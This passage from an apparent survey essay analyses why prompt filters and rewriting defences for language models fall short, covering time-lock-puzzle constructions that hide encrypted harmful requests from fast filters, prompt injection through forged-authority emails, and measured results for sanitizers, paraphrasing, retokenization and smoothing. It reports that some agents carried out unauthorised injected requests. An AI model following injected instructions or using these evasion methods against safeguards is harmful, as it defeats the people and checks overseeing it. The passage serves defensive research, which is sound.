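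The assumption about ε is harder to meet than it looks. If 1,000 attacks still work, a 1% chance of finding each one means that testing must find at least ten per round on average. If testing finds at most one attack per round, ε can be no higher than 0.1% at the start, and the same guarantee takes 9,904 rounds. There are so many possible prompts that even if only a tiny fraction are attacks, there are too many to repair one by one. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only when one repair covers a family of related attacks, so that N is the number of families rather than prompts. Majumdar and Chavan extend their results to such repairs.

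They also consider a set of attacks that grows, for example because a new model accepts longer conversations. Each attack still gets its repair eventually, but there may never be a time when the defence covers all of them. If the attacks form an endless list and the defence covers the first t of them in round t, an attacker who knows the list can always use attack t + 1.

The assumption that repairs last also needs evidence, since Majumdar and Chavan cite work showing that further training can weaken a model's safety training. Their theorem also sets no limit on false refusals, so it allows a defence that covers every attack before the first round by refusing every prompt.

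### Filters that are much faster than the model

Even if a procedure can classify prompts correctly, a filter may not have time to run it. Developers want filters to use little computing power, but a filter as capable as the model would need about as much as the model does. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

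The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One kind starts from a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can skip the repeated squaring. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and changing the exponent by a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 doesn't change the remainder. Since 1,024 is 4 more than a multiple of 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

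Cryptographers believe that when the primes are very large, nobody can take the shortcut without knowing them, and that extra processors do not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The time to solve the puzzle therefore grows in proportion to t. Ball and colleagues choose t so that the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The encrypted text looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. Innocent prompts also involve random choices, since people can word the same question in many ways. The construction uses the encrypted text in place of those choices, so the resulting prompt reads like an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues design the model to recover the hidden request and follow it.

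The filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones in the time it has, so it must pass both at almost the same rate. If it passes 99% of innocent prompts, it also passes close to 99% of the harmful ones. The argument holds only if innocent prompts vary a great deal, because otherwise there would not be enough random choices to encode the message.

The theorem rules out a general method for making fast filters that work for any model without access to its internals. It does not show that any existing chatbot has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour is contrived, but note that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked theoretical. One such flaw cost users of the Ethereum blockchain more than $60 million in 2016. They also prove versions of the theorem for slower filters, with any running time that cryptographers would consider feasible,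 but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key that the attacker uses.

The theorem covers only filters outside the model. A developer can respond by using a probe that reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's final classifier system does. Such a probe can draw on computation the model has already done, which would take too long to run in a separate filter.

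Ball and colleagues show that rewriting prompts to destroy the hidden message also fails if the message can survive the edits the filter is allowed to make. They show this using ideas from watermarking, a way of marking a model's text so that its origin remains detectable after editing. No known watermark provably survives every edit that preserves meaning, so the result depends on which edits the filter may use. It does not cover a filter that replaces the whole prompt with "Hello", for example, because that destroys any message.

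Checking the model's answer instead of the prompt works when harm is easy to recognise, as with a known secret. But Ball and colleagues also construct a case in which the harm in an answer is hidden behind a puzzle, and no efficient output filter can detect it, even one that runs for longer than the model. A less artificial example of harm that is hard to judge would be a complicated business plan whose harmful effect nobody can foresee.

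### The difficulty of designing a defence

Finding a good filter can be harder than running one. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study models that must not reveal protected content and whose prompts and answers are limited in length. They assume the auditor has a full description of the model and a quick test for whether an answer leaks. They classify three questions by difficulty for models that always give the same answer to the same prompt.

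| Question | Class | Evidence for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does some prompt cause a leak? | NP-complete | The prompt, which anyone can check by running the model |
| Is every prompt free of leaks? | co-NP-complete | No short proof known in general |
| Does some defence preserve the listed benign outputs and stop every leak? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Even the defence itself is not enough |

Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") is a class of yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a d such that, for every p, some quickly checkable condition holds?" Here d is a defence of limited length and p is a prompt. A question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Checking a proposed defence still means showing that no prompt leaks, which is the co-NP-complete question.

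To prove this, Feng and Stiller turn logical formulas into models. For example, suppose the defence d and the prompt p are each 0 or 1, and the formula is "d = 1 or p = 0". The model leaks exactly when the formula is false. With d = 0 it leaks on the prompt p = 1, but with d = 1 it never leaks, so d = 1 is a successful defence. The same construction works for formulas with many variables. A fast method for deciding whether a defence exists would therefore also quickly decide whether some setting of the defence variables makes a formula true for every prompt.

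Trying every combination of defence and prompt soon becomes impractical. With 20 bits for the defence and 30 for the prompt, there are already about 10¹⁵ combinations. A method that is fast on every case exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

Unlike the time-lock result, this one doesn't need cryptography, but it too concerns the worst case, so a particular model may still be easy to defend. The difficulty also depends on which defences the designer may use. If the designer can make the system refuse every prompt except the listed benign ones, a defence is easy to find, provided that the listed answers do not leak. Such a system would preserve the listed outputs but be almost useless, so preserving a list of outputs is a much weaker requirement than preserving every safe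 prompt.

Feng and Stiller also found easier cases. If the designer chooses from a short, explicit list of defences, the problem is co-NP-complete rather than Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For a restricted kind of attention model, in which each part of the computation depends on only a few neighbouring tokens until one final step combines the parts, an algorithm can certify in a reasonable time that there are no leaks. Allowing two layers that each draw on the whole prompt can make certification hard again.

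An auditor can test every prompt if the set is small enough. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the answers to 4,096 prompts for each secret. Thirty combinations of secret and model leaked on at least one prompt. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would find no leak in about 41% of these combinations. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a sample of that size misses it 93.75% of the time.

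### When safe and unsafe requests look the same

More computing power does not help if the filter lacks the information it needs. Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The request is legitimate if the claim is true and an attack if it is false, but the text is the same either way. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives this example and draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which the same information flow can be appropriate in one setting and inappropriate in another.

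Their formal result compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things, including its history, memory and the results of any checks. Acting is appropriate in one and harmful in the other, but the agent must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An input filter usually observes less than the agent, so it faces at least as many such pairs.

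The best choice of p then depends on the stakes. Suppose one refund request in 100 is forged, and each genuine refund the agent handles automatically saves £10. Acting on all 100 requests saves £990 on the 99 genuine ones. The agent should therefore act on them all if the forged request costs £500, but refuse them all if it costs £5,000. A better detector of suspicious wording would not change this calculation, because the forged and genuine requests are worded identically.

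Whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If the agent can ask the department head, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every system has such a pair, but they argue less formally that some ambiguity will remain, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each method of verification covers only some of them. Their argument is plausible for an agent that deals with many strangers, but much less so for one with a narrow task and good records.

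In their experiments, current systems handled context poorly. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing 4,200 emails that claimed false authority from 4,200 closely matched neutral ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers saw only the emails, not the user's instructions. In a separate test, an automated attacker induced an email assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that the attacker had not refined.

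Some of the failures were avoidable, however, because the agents lacked a clear instruction that the user could easily have supplied. In another test, agents received one authorised and one unauthorised request in the same email thread. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

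Sometimes a prompt's safety depends on how the answer will be used, which a safeguard cannot know when it decides whether to allow the request. Vassilev points out that the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a criminal. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* considers such dual-use requests, where the same answer can help a professional or an attacker. If an attacker can copy all the information the safeguard receives, including the earlier conversation, the attacker gets the same treatment as the professional. For example, if a service gives real chemists a useful answer 95% of the time, it also gives one to a perfect imitator 95% of the time.

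A service cannot combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access. The paper calls this a trilemma, and it is unrelated to the one about continuity. The paper proposes giving up some openness by asking for a credential that is hard to copy and predicts how the person will use the answer. Suppose the service answers only people with a credential, and one attacker in 50 can obtain one. The average attacker's chance of a useful answer falls from 95% to 1.9%, but an attacker with a credential still has a 95% chance. Legitimate users without a credential get no answer.

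Designers of agents can also control actions instead of trying to recognise hostile text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a small body of fixed code, containing no language model, that must authorise every privileged action. The code still applies if hostile text completely controls the model that plans the agent's work. In the refund example, the code could check for the approval in the finance system instead of relying on the email.

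If a genuine approval is missing from the finance system, the code blocks a legitimate refund, which amounts to choosing p = 0. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) accepts blocking some legitimate actions. It notes that some tasks in two standard tests require the agent to rely on untrusted content it cannot verify, and that no agent can complete those tasks with a safety guarantee.

### How these assumptions differ from the continuity theorem's

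The theorem of Bhatt and colleagues shows that a continuous wrapper fails even if its designer knows the exact score of every prompt and has unlimited time to compute the wrapper. The other results make no assumptions about continuity and instead assume limits on knowledge or computing time.

| Source | Main assumptions | What the filter or its designer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Connected prompt space, continuous score and wrapper | Nothing |
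| Vassilev | Fixed checker, infinitely many banned prompts | Proofs about program length, which a filter does not need |
| *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* | Programs with no time limit | A method that is right for every program |
| Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles, a specially built model, varied innocent prompts | Time to do the model's computation |
| Feng and Stiller | Worst-case models, bounded prompts and defences | A fast way to find or check a defence |
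| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Two situations with identical observations | A fact that separates them |

The results on computation do not rule out a perfect hard-blocking filter for text, but such a filter may be too hard to find or too slow to run. The designer would then have to rely on an estimated score, with its errors.

The results on context raise a different problem, which is that a prompt may not have a single score. If the same text is harmless from one sender and dangerous from another, f is not a function of the text alone. The designer can make f well defined by adding verified facts about the sender to the input, or by averaging over everyone who might send the prompt, but averaging can hide the danger. Suppose one sender in 1,000 will misuse the answer, and misuse scores 1 while ordinary use scores 0. The prompt's average score is 0.001, far below a threshold of 0.5, so a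 utility-preserving filter must pass it unchanged, even when the sender is the one who will misuse the answer.

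## Lossy rewriting and what it costs

A designer can also keep continuity and completeness and let the wrapper change some safe prompts. The wrapper may change only a thin band of prompts next to the threshold or almost everything that legitimate users send, depending on the shape of the safe region and how steep the wrapper is.

### The constant map and smaller losses

At the extreme, a wrapper can ignore its input. Bhatt and colleagues consider the constant map D(x) = x₀, which replaces every prompt with one fixed safe prompt x₀. The map is continuous and complete but useless, since the model receives the same prompt whatever the user typed. They use it to show that the trilemma needs utility preservation (Counterexample C.3) and that it is not enough to require only that safe prompts remain safe (Remark 4.6).

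On the project's website, Bhatt and colleagues write that dropping utility preservation results in a "constant (or generally lossy) map" and that "Utility is destroyed". A constant map does destroy utility, but not every lossy map does.

Suppose again that prompts lie on a line, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and let D(x) = min(x, 0.45). This wrapper leaves prompts up to 0.45 unchanged and sends every higher prompt to 0.45. It is continuous, and it is complete because no output scores above 0.45. Among safe prompts, it changes only those between 0.45 and 0.5, a tenth of the safe region, and moves each by less than 0.05. A cap of 0.499 would change only 0.2% of the safe region. Any cap below 0.5 gives a complete wrapper, so there is no smallest possible loss.

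By Theorem 4.5, if a continuous wrapper D changes the score f of every safe prompt by at most ε, then some prompt z has f(z) = τ and f(D(z)) ≥ τ − ε. The proof is the same as for score-preserving wrappers, except that the change in score is at least −ε, rather than exactly 0, throughout the closure of the safe region.

For min(x, 0.45), the smallest possible ε is 0.05. The theorem then requires the output at z = 0.5 to score at least 0.45. It scores exactly that, and the wrapper is still complete. The impossibility therefore does not survive approximate score preservation, although Bhatt and colleagues introduce the theorem by claiming that it does. Only a limit on the safety margin survives, because a wrapper that hardly changes safe scores cannot push the score at z far below the threshold.

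The theorem also does not distinguish a useful wrapper from a useless one. For example, a constant map that sends every prompt to 0.2 changes safe scores by up to 0.3. The bound at z is then 0.2, which this map also meets exactly.

### The safe prompts that a complete wrapper must change

On many spaces, the outputs of a continuous and complete wrapper must all score below the threshold by at least some fixed margin. Suppose X is connected, contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and is compact, which for a set in Euclidean space means closed and bounded. The interval [0,1] and the cube of all images of a given size are compact. As in the earlier argument on the line, the wrapper's outputs have a highest score, τ − m for some m above 0. The wrapper must therefore change every safe prompt that scores between τ − m and τ. Such prompts exist because a continuous score on a connected space takes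 every value between τ − m and the score of any unsafe prompt.

The designer can make m as small as they like on the line, but not zero. If X is not compact, the gap can shrink toward zero far out in X. For example, let X be the plane, let a prompt's score be its first coordinate, and let τ = 0.5. A wrapper can cap the first coordinate at 0.5 − 0.05/(1 + |y|), where y is the second coordinate. Every output is then strictly safe, but the band of changed safe prompts narrows from a width of 0.05 at y = 0 to 0.005 at y = 9.

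Even without compactness, a complete wrapper D changes safe prompts all along the edge of the safe region. It must move any prompt z on that edge by some distance d > 0. Suppose D is K-Lipschitz. If it leaves a prompt x unchanged, then the distance from x to D(z) is at most K·dist(x, z). The route from z to x and on to D(z) is at least d long, so (K + 1)·dist(x, z) ≥ d. The wrapper must change every prompt closer to z than d/(K + 1), including some safe ones.

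A steeper wrapper can leave more safe prompts unchanged. Suppose a designer wants the wrapper to move the prompt at 0.5 on the line to 0.3, a distance of d = 0.2. The wrapper can leave prompts unchanged up to some point, after which its output falls steadily to 0.3 for the prompt at 0.5 and stays at 0.3 for every prompt beyond it.

| Steepness K | Prompts left unchanged | Share of safe region changed |
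|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.4 | 20% |
| 19 | Up to 0.49 | 2% |
| 199 | Up to 0.499 | 0.2% |

Each row meets the limit d/(K + 1) exactly. As K grows, the wrapper comes closer to hard blocking.

A thin band can still contain most of the safe region if prompts vary along many dimensions. Let a prompt's score be its distance from the origin in n-dimensional space, with τ = 0.5, and let the wrapper pull every prompt scoring above 0.45 straight back to 0.45. The unchanged prompts form a ball with 90% of the safe region's radius, so the wrapper changes 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the safe region's volume. That is 19% in two dimensions, 65% in ten and more than 99.99% in a hundred.

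However, if most real requests score well below the threshold τ, the wrapper changes few of them, even if much of the volume lies in the band between τ − m and τ. A designer would need to measure how many real requests score in that band.

### Safe regions with several pieces or a hole

The loss can be far greater if the safe region has several separate pieces. Because the wrapper is continuous, it maps a connected prompt space to a connected set of outputs. If the wrapper is also complete, that set lies inside the safe region and, being connected, must lie within a single piece. The wrapper therefore replaces every prompt in the other pieces.

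In the earlier example with two safe regions, f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 0.5| and τ = 0.6, so prompts below 0.3 and above 0.7 are safe. The wrapper min(x, 0.29) is continuous and complete, but it changes the safe prompts between 0.29 and 0.3 and all those above 0.7, which together make up 52% of the safe region. It even changes the prompt at 1, which scores 0 and is farther from the unsafe region than any other prompt on the right. If the safe region had ten separate pieces that each received an equal share of safe requests, any continuous and complete wrapper would replace at least 90% of those requests.

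A designer cannot detect this loss by looking at scores. The wrapper that sends x to the smallest of x, 1 − x and 0.29 folds the right-hand piece onto the left one. It changes each safe prompt's score by less than 0.02, but it replaces every prompt in the right-hand piece. If the right-hand piece held chemistry homework and the left-hand piece held recipes, students asking for homework help would get answers about cooking.

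A hole in the safe region also forces changes far from the threshold. In the earlier ring example, prompts more than 0.5 from the centre of a disc are safe and the rest are unsafe. A continuous wrapper that leaves every prompt on the outer circle unchanged must produce every point of the disc, including the unsafe centre. A complete wrapper must therefore change at least one prompt on the outer circle, where the score is 0. The same argument applies to every concentric circle in the ring, so the wrapper changes prompts at every distance from the inner edge to the outer edge.

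This cut can be narrow. Removing a thin wedge from the ring, along with a thin layer at its inner edge, leaves a solid horseshoe. An earlier section showed that a continuous map can send everything else into a horseshoe without moving the prompts already there. Most users would notice no change, but those with prompts in the wedge would get answers to questions different from the ones they asked.

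### Paraphrasing and retokenization

For text, continuity alone does not force any of these losses, because every wrapper on a discrete space is continuous. A more informative test of a text rewriter is whether a small edit to the prompt changes the output by a similarly small amount. The losses researchers have measured come from how the rewriters work and the mistakes they make.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of two rewriting defences. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens before it reached the protected model. The attacks added machine-generated text to harmful requests, and the researchers expected paraphrasing to remove that text but keep the meaning of ordinary users' prompts.

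| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, paraphrased | Harmful requests that worked without attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all the benefit of the attack text for Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, because Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without the attack text, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful.

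Paraphrasing the prompts lowered scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Jain and colleagues suspect that scores fell partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewording it, and Vicuna responded to that answer by thanking the user for the information.

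This loss affects all prompts, because the paraphraser rewrites a request for a poem just as it rewrites a suspicious request. The wrapper also isn't continuous in the useful sense, because it chooses its words partly at random and sometimes replaced a harmful prompt with a stock refusal, so a small change of wording could change the whole output. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. That would confine the loss to flagged prompts, but the output would jump at the boundary between flagged and unflagged prompts.

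Their other defence, retokenization, splits some tokens into smaller ones without changing any words, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The researchers hoped this would break up attack text that relied on particular tokens, while models would cope with ordinary text split in unusual ways. The table gives results for the setting that worked best on these two models.

| Model | Attacks that worked, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate, before and after |
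|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% → 52% | 54.41% → 47.64% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% → 52% | 53.23% → 48.94% |

Retokenization lowered answer quality by several points and still let half the attacks through. It also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model was trained to refuse them only in their usual tokens. A wrapper can thus leave every character of a prompt unchanged and still make the prompt less useful. Whether retokenization "preserves" a prompt depends on whether X consists of texts or of token sequences. On token sequences, it changes prompts of every kind, near the threshold or far from it, and because it splits tokens at random, the same prompt can come out differently each time.

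### Purifying images

Image purification fits the theorem's assumptions better, because the space of images is connected if we ignore the rounding of pixel values. Nie and colleagues (2022) add random noise to an image to drown out an attacker's small alterations. They then use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, to remove the noise and produce a plausible clean image.

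Once the noise is fixed, each step is a continuous calculation on brightness values, so similar images have similar outputs. How similar the outputs are depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. The trilemma does not rule out completeness here, because the purifier changes safe images too.

As a simplified example, suppose brightness values in natural images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the purifier adds noise with variance 0.25. The best estimate of the original value is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the noisy one. For fixed noise, the purifier shrinks both an attacker's alteration and every genuine difference between images by 20%. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.8, but a utility-preserving wrapper must have a constant of at least 1. A real diffusion model captures far more of the structure of images and can keep much more genuine detail, but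 it still processes every image, including unattacked ones.

A continuous filter that alters safe prompts may still fail to block every unsafe one. Jain and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet broken this purifier, but they cited two analyses suggesting that it could be broken with enough computation.

### Deleting suspicious text

Sanitizers try to limit the loss by changing only the suspicious part of a prompt. *PISanitizer* finds that part by telling a separate language model to follow any instructions in a document. The model generates a single token, and the sanitizer measures the attention each document token received, which indicates how much that token influenced the result. It removes the tokens with high attention, grouping neighbouring ones because injected instructions usually occupy consecutive tokens. Injected instructions that influence the model more strongly are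 therefore easier to find.

The attention weights vary continuously with the model's numerical inputs, but the method removes a token only when its weight passes a cut-off, so a tiny change in weight can decide whether the token stays. The method should mainly remove text that resembles an instruction, wherever it appears. *PISanitizer* assumes that the documents a model works on generally contain no instructions, and reports that the method keeps them useful. That assumption fits an encyclopedia article better than a recipe or a software manual, whose instructions may be what the user wants.

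In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) use a language model, the Sanitizer, to filter what tools return to an agent. It is also given the user's task, and it removes suspected attacks before the output reaches the agent. A second component, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. They tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

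| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack in this test. When there was no attack, it lowered the task completion rate by about 9 percentage points, although the rates with and without it each have an uncertainty of more than 5 points. Adding the Minimizer lowered completion further because it sometimes removed details that the task needed.

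The Sanitizer raises the completion rate by 19.14 points on attacked tasks and lowers it by 8.93 points on the rest, so it increases the total number of tasks completed only if attacks affect more than about 32% of them. Few services face attacks that often. For most, the reason to use the Sanitizer is to prevent harm, even though users will complete fewer tasks.

On a second test, Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced successful attacks from 68.75% to 16.33%. Completion fell from 72.83% to 64.25% without attacks and from 68.75% to 63.42% with them. On a third test, τ-bench, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found no loss of utility. They also warn that the attacks in existing benchmarks are weak, so an attack success rate of zero does not show that the Sanitizer stops every attack.

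This design does not make the Sanitizer continuous in the useful sense, because changing a few words can determine whether the language model keeps or removes a paragraph. Since the Sanitizer has access to the user's task, it can in principle keep an instruction that the task needs, which a sanitizer given only the document cannot do reliably.

### Measuring what a defence drops

When an attack fails, the model may have handled the suspicious text properly or ignored it, and a count of successful attacks does not distinguish the two. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does. In one example, the researchers insert the question "What state is Stanford University in?" into a document and ask the model to list the universities in it. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". A model that treats it as part of the document includes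 Stanford in the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

The test has 1,168 such examples in translation, editing, extraction and counting. Security is the share of examples in which the model did not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore it. None of the 48 models and settings scored highly on both. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with four defences:

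| Version | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows need not add up to 100%, because a model can translate a question and also answer it, or produce something else entirely.

Most of these defences change the model instead of wrapping it, so the trilemma does not apply to them. SecAlign retrains the model, while ISE and ASIDE change how it handles instructions and data internally. DefensiveTokens is closer to a wrapper because it adds the same few specially trained tokens to every input. This step is continuous in the sense that one edit to the prompt causes one edit to the resulting input. It changes every prompt, but relies on the model to ignore injected instructions.

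SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens loses much more information because it makes the model ignore inserted text more often. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), the research note that accompanies the study, reports on the 574 examples in which the undefended model obeyed the inserted text. With SecAlign, the model processed the text as data in 54% of these examples and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%.

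The fidelity score overstates the trade-off. It counts an output as faithful unless it ignores the inserted text, even if the model abandons the translation and only answers the inserted question. SecAlign lowers fidelity from 92.3% to 73.9%, but it raises the share of examples in which the model processes the inserted text as data from 50.2% to 67.0%. For a user who needs the whole document translated, the defended model is therefore both more secure and more useful when the document contains an attack.

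The loss affects text that looks like an instruction, and its size depends on the task. SecAlign's version of the 8B model ignored the inserted text in 53.5% of the editing examples, but in only 17.7% of a sample from the other three tasks. Hermon and colleagues trained this model further to prefer processing the text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. Although none of the training examples involved editing, the share ignored in editing fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share obeyed stayed below 1.2%. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable. The earlier training had taught the model not to obey such text, but had not taught it to still translate or edit that text.

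How much loss a sanitizer should accept depends on the costs of successful attacks and missing text. Suppose a passage is an attack with probability α. Keeping it has an expected cost of α times the cost of a successful attack, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) times the cost of a missing passage. Dropping it is better when α exceeds the cost of a missing passage divided by the sum of the two costs. If a successful attack costs £99 and a missing passage £1, the sanitizer should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator who loses £9 over a missing passage and £1 over an attack, the cut-off is 90%, so a sanitizer with one fixed cut-off cannot suit both cases.

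The study used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defence, so its security figures may be too favourable.

### Attacks that survive rewording

Rewriting works best against attacks that depend on particular words or tokens. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences on six open-weight models against attacks written in ordinary, fluent language. Three of the defences make several altered copies of the prompt and take a majority vote over the results. SmoothLLM makes ten copies with random character changes, semantic smoothing makes seven reworded copies, and self-denoised smoothing makes seven copies in which the model fills in masked words.

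| Defence | Average share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% |

Chance could explain each of these differences from the undefended average. Four of the six models refused every attack without any defence, so there was nothing to improve. With self-denoised smoothing, the attack success rate for the other two fell from 56% to 28% for Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% for Phi-4.

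Pratap and colleagues attribute the weak results to the rewriter's aim of preserving meaning. If a prompt is dangerous because of what it means, a rewrite with the same meaning is still dangerous. Such a rewriter cannot be complete, no matter how many safe prompts it also changes.

SmoothLLM is the closest to continuous of the three. If the random choices stay the same, replacing one character of the prompt changes at most one character in each copy. The two methods that use a language model to rewrite the prompt have no such limit. All three alter harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the loss can affect any prompt. Pratap and colleagues did not measure how much worse the answers to harmless prompts became. SmoothLLM also requires extra computation, because it generates ten responses for every prompt, including those that nobody has tampered with.
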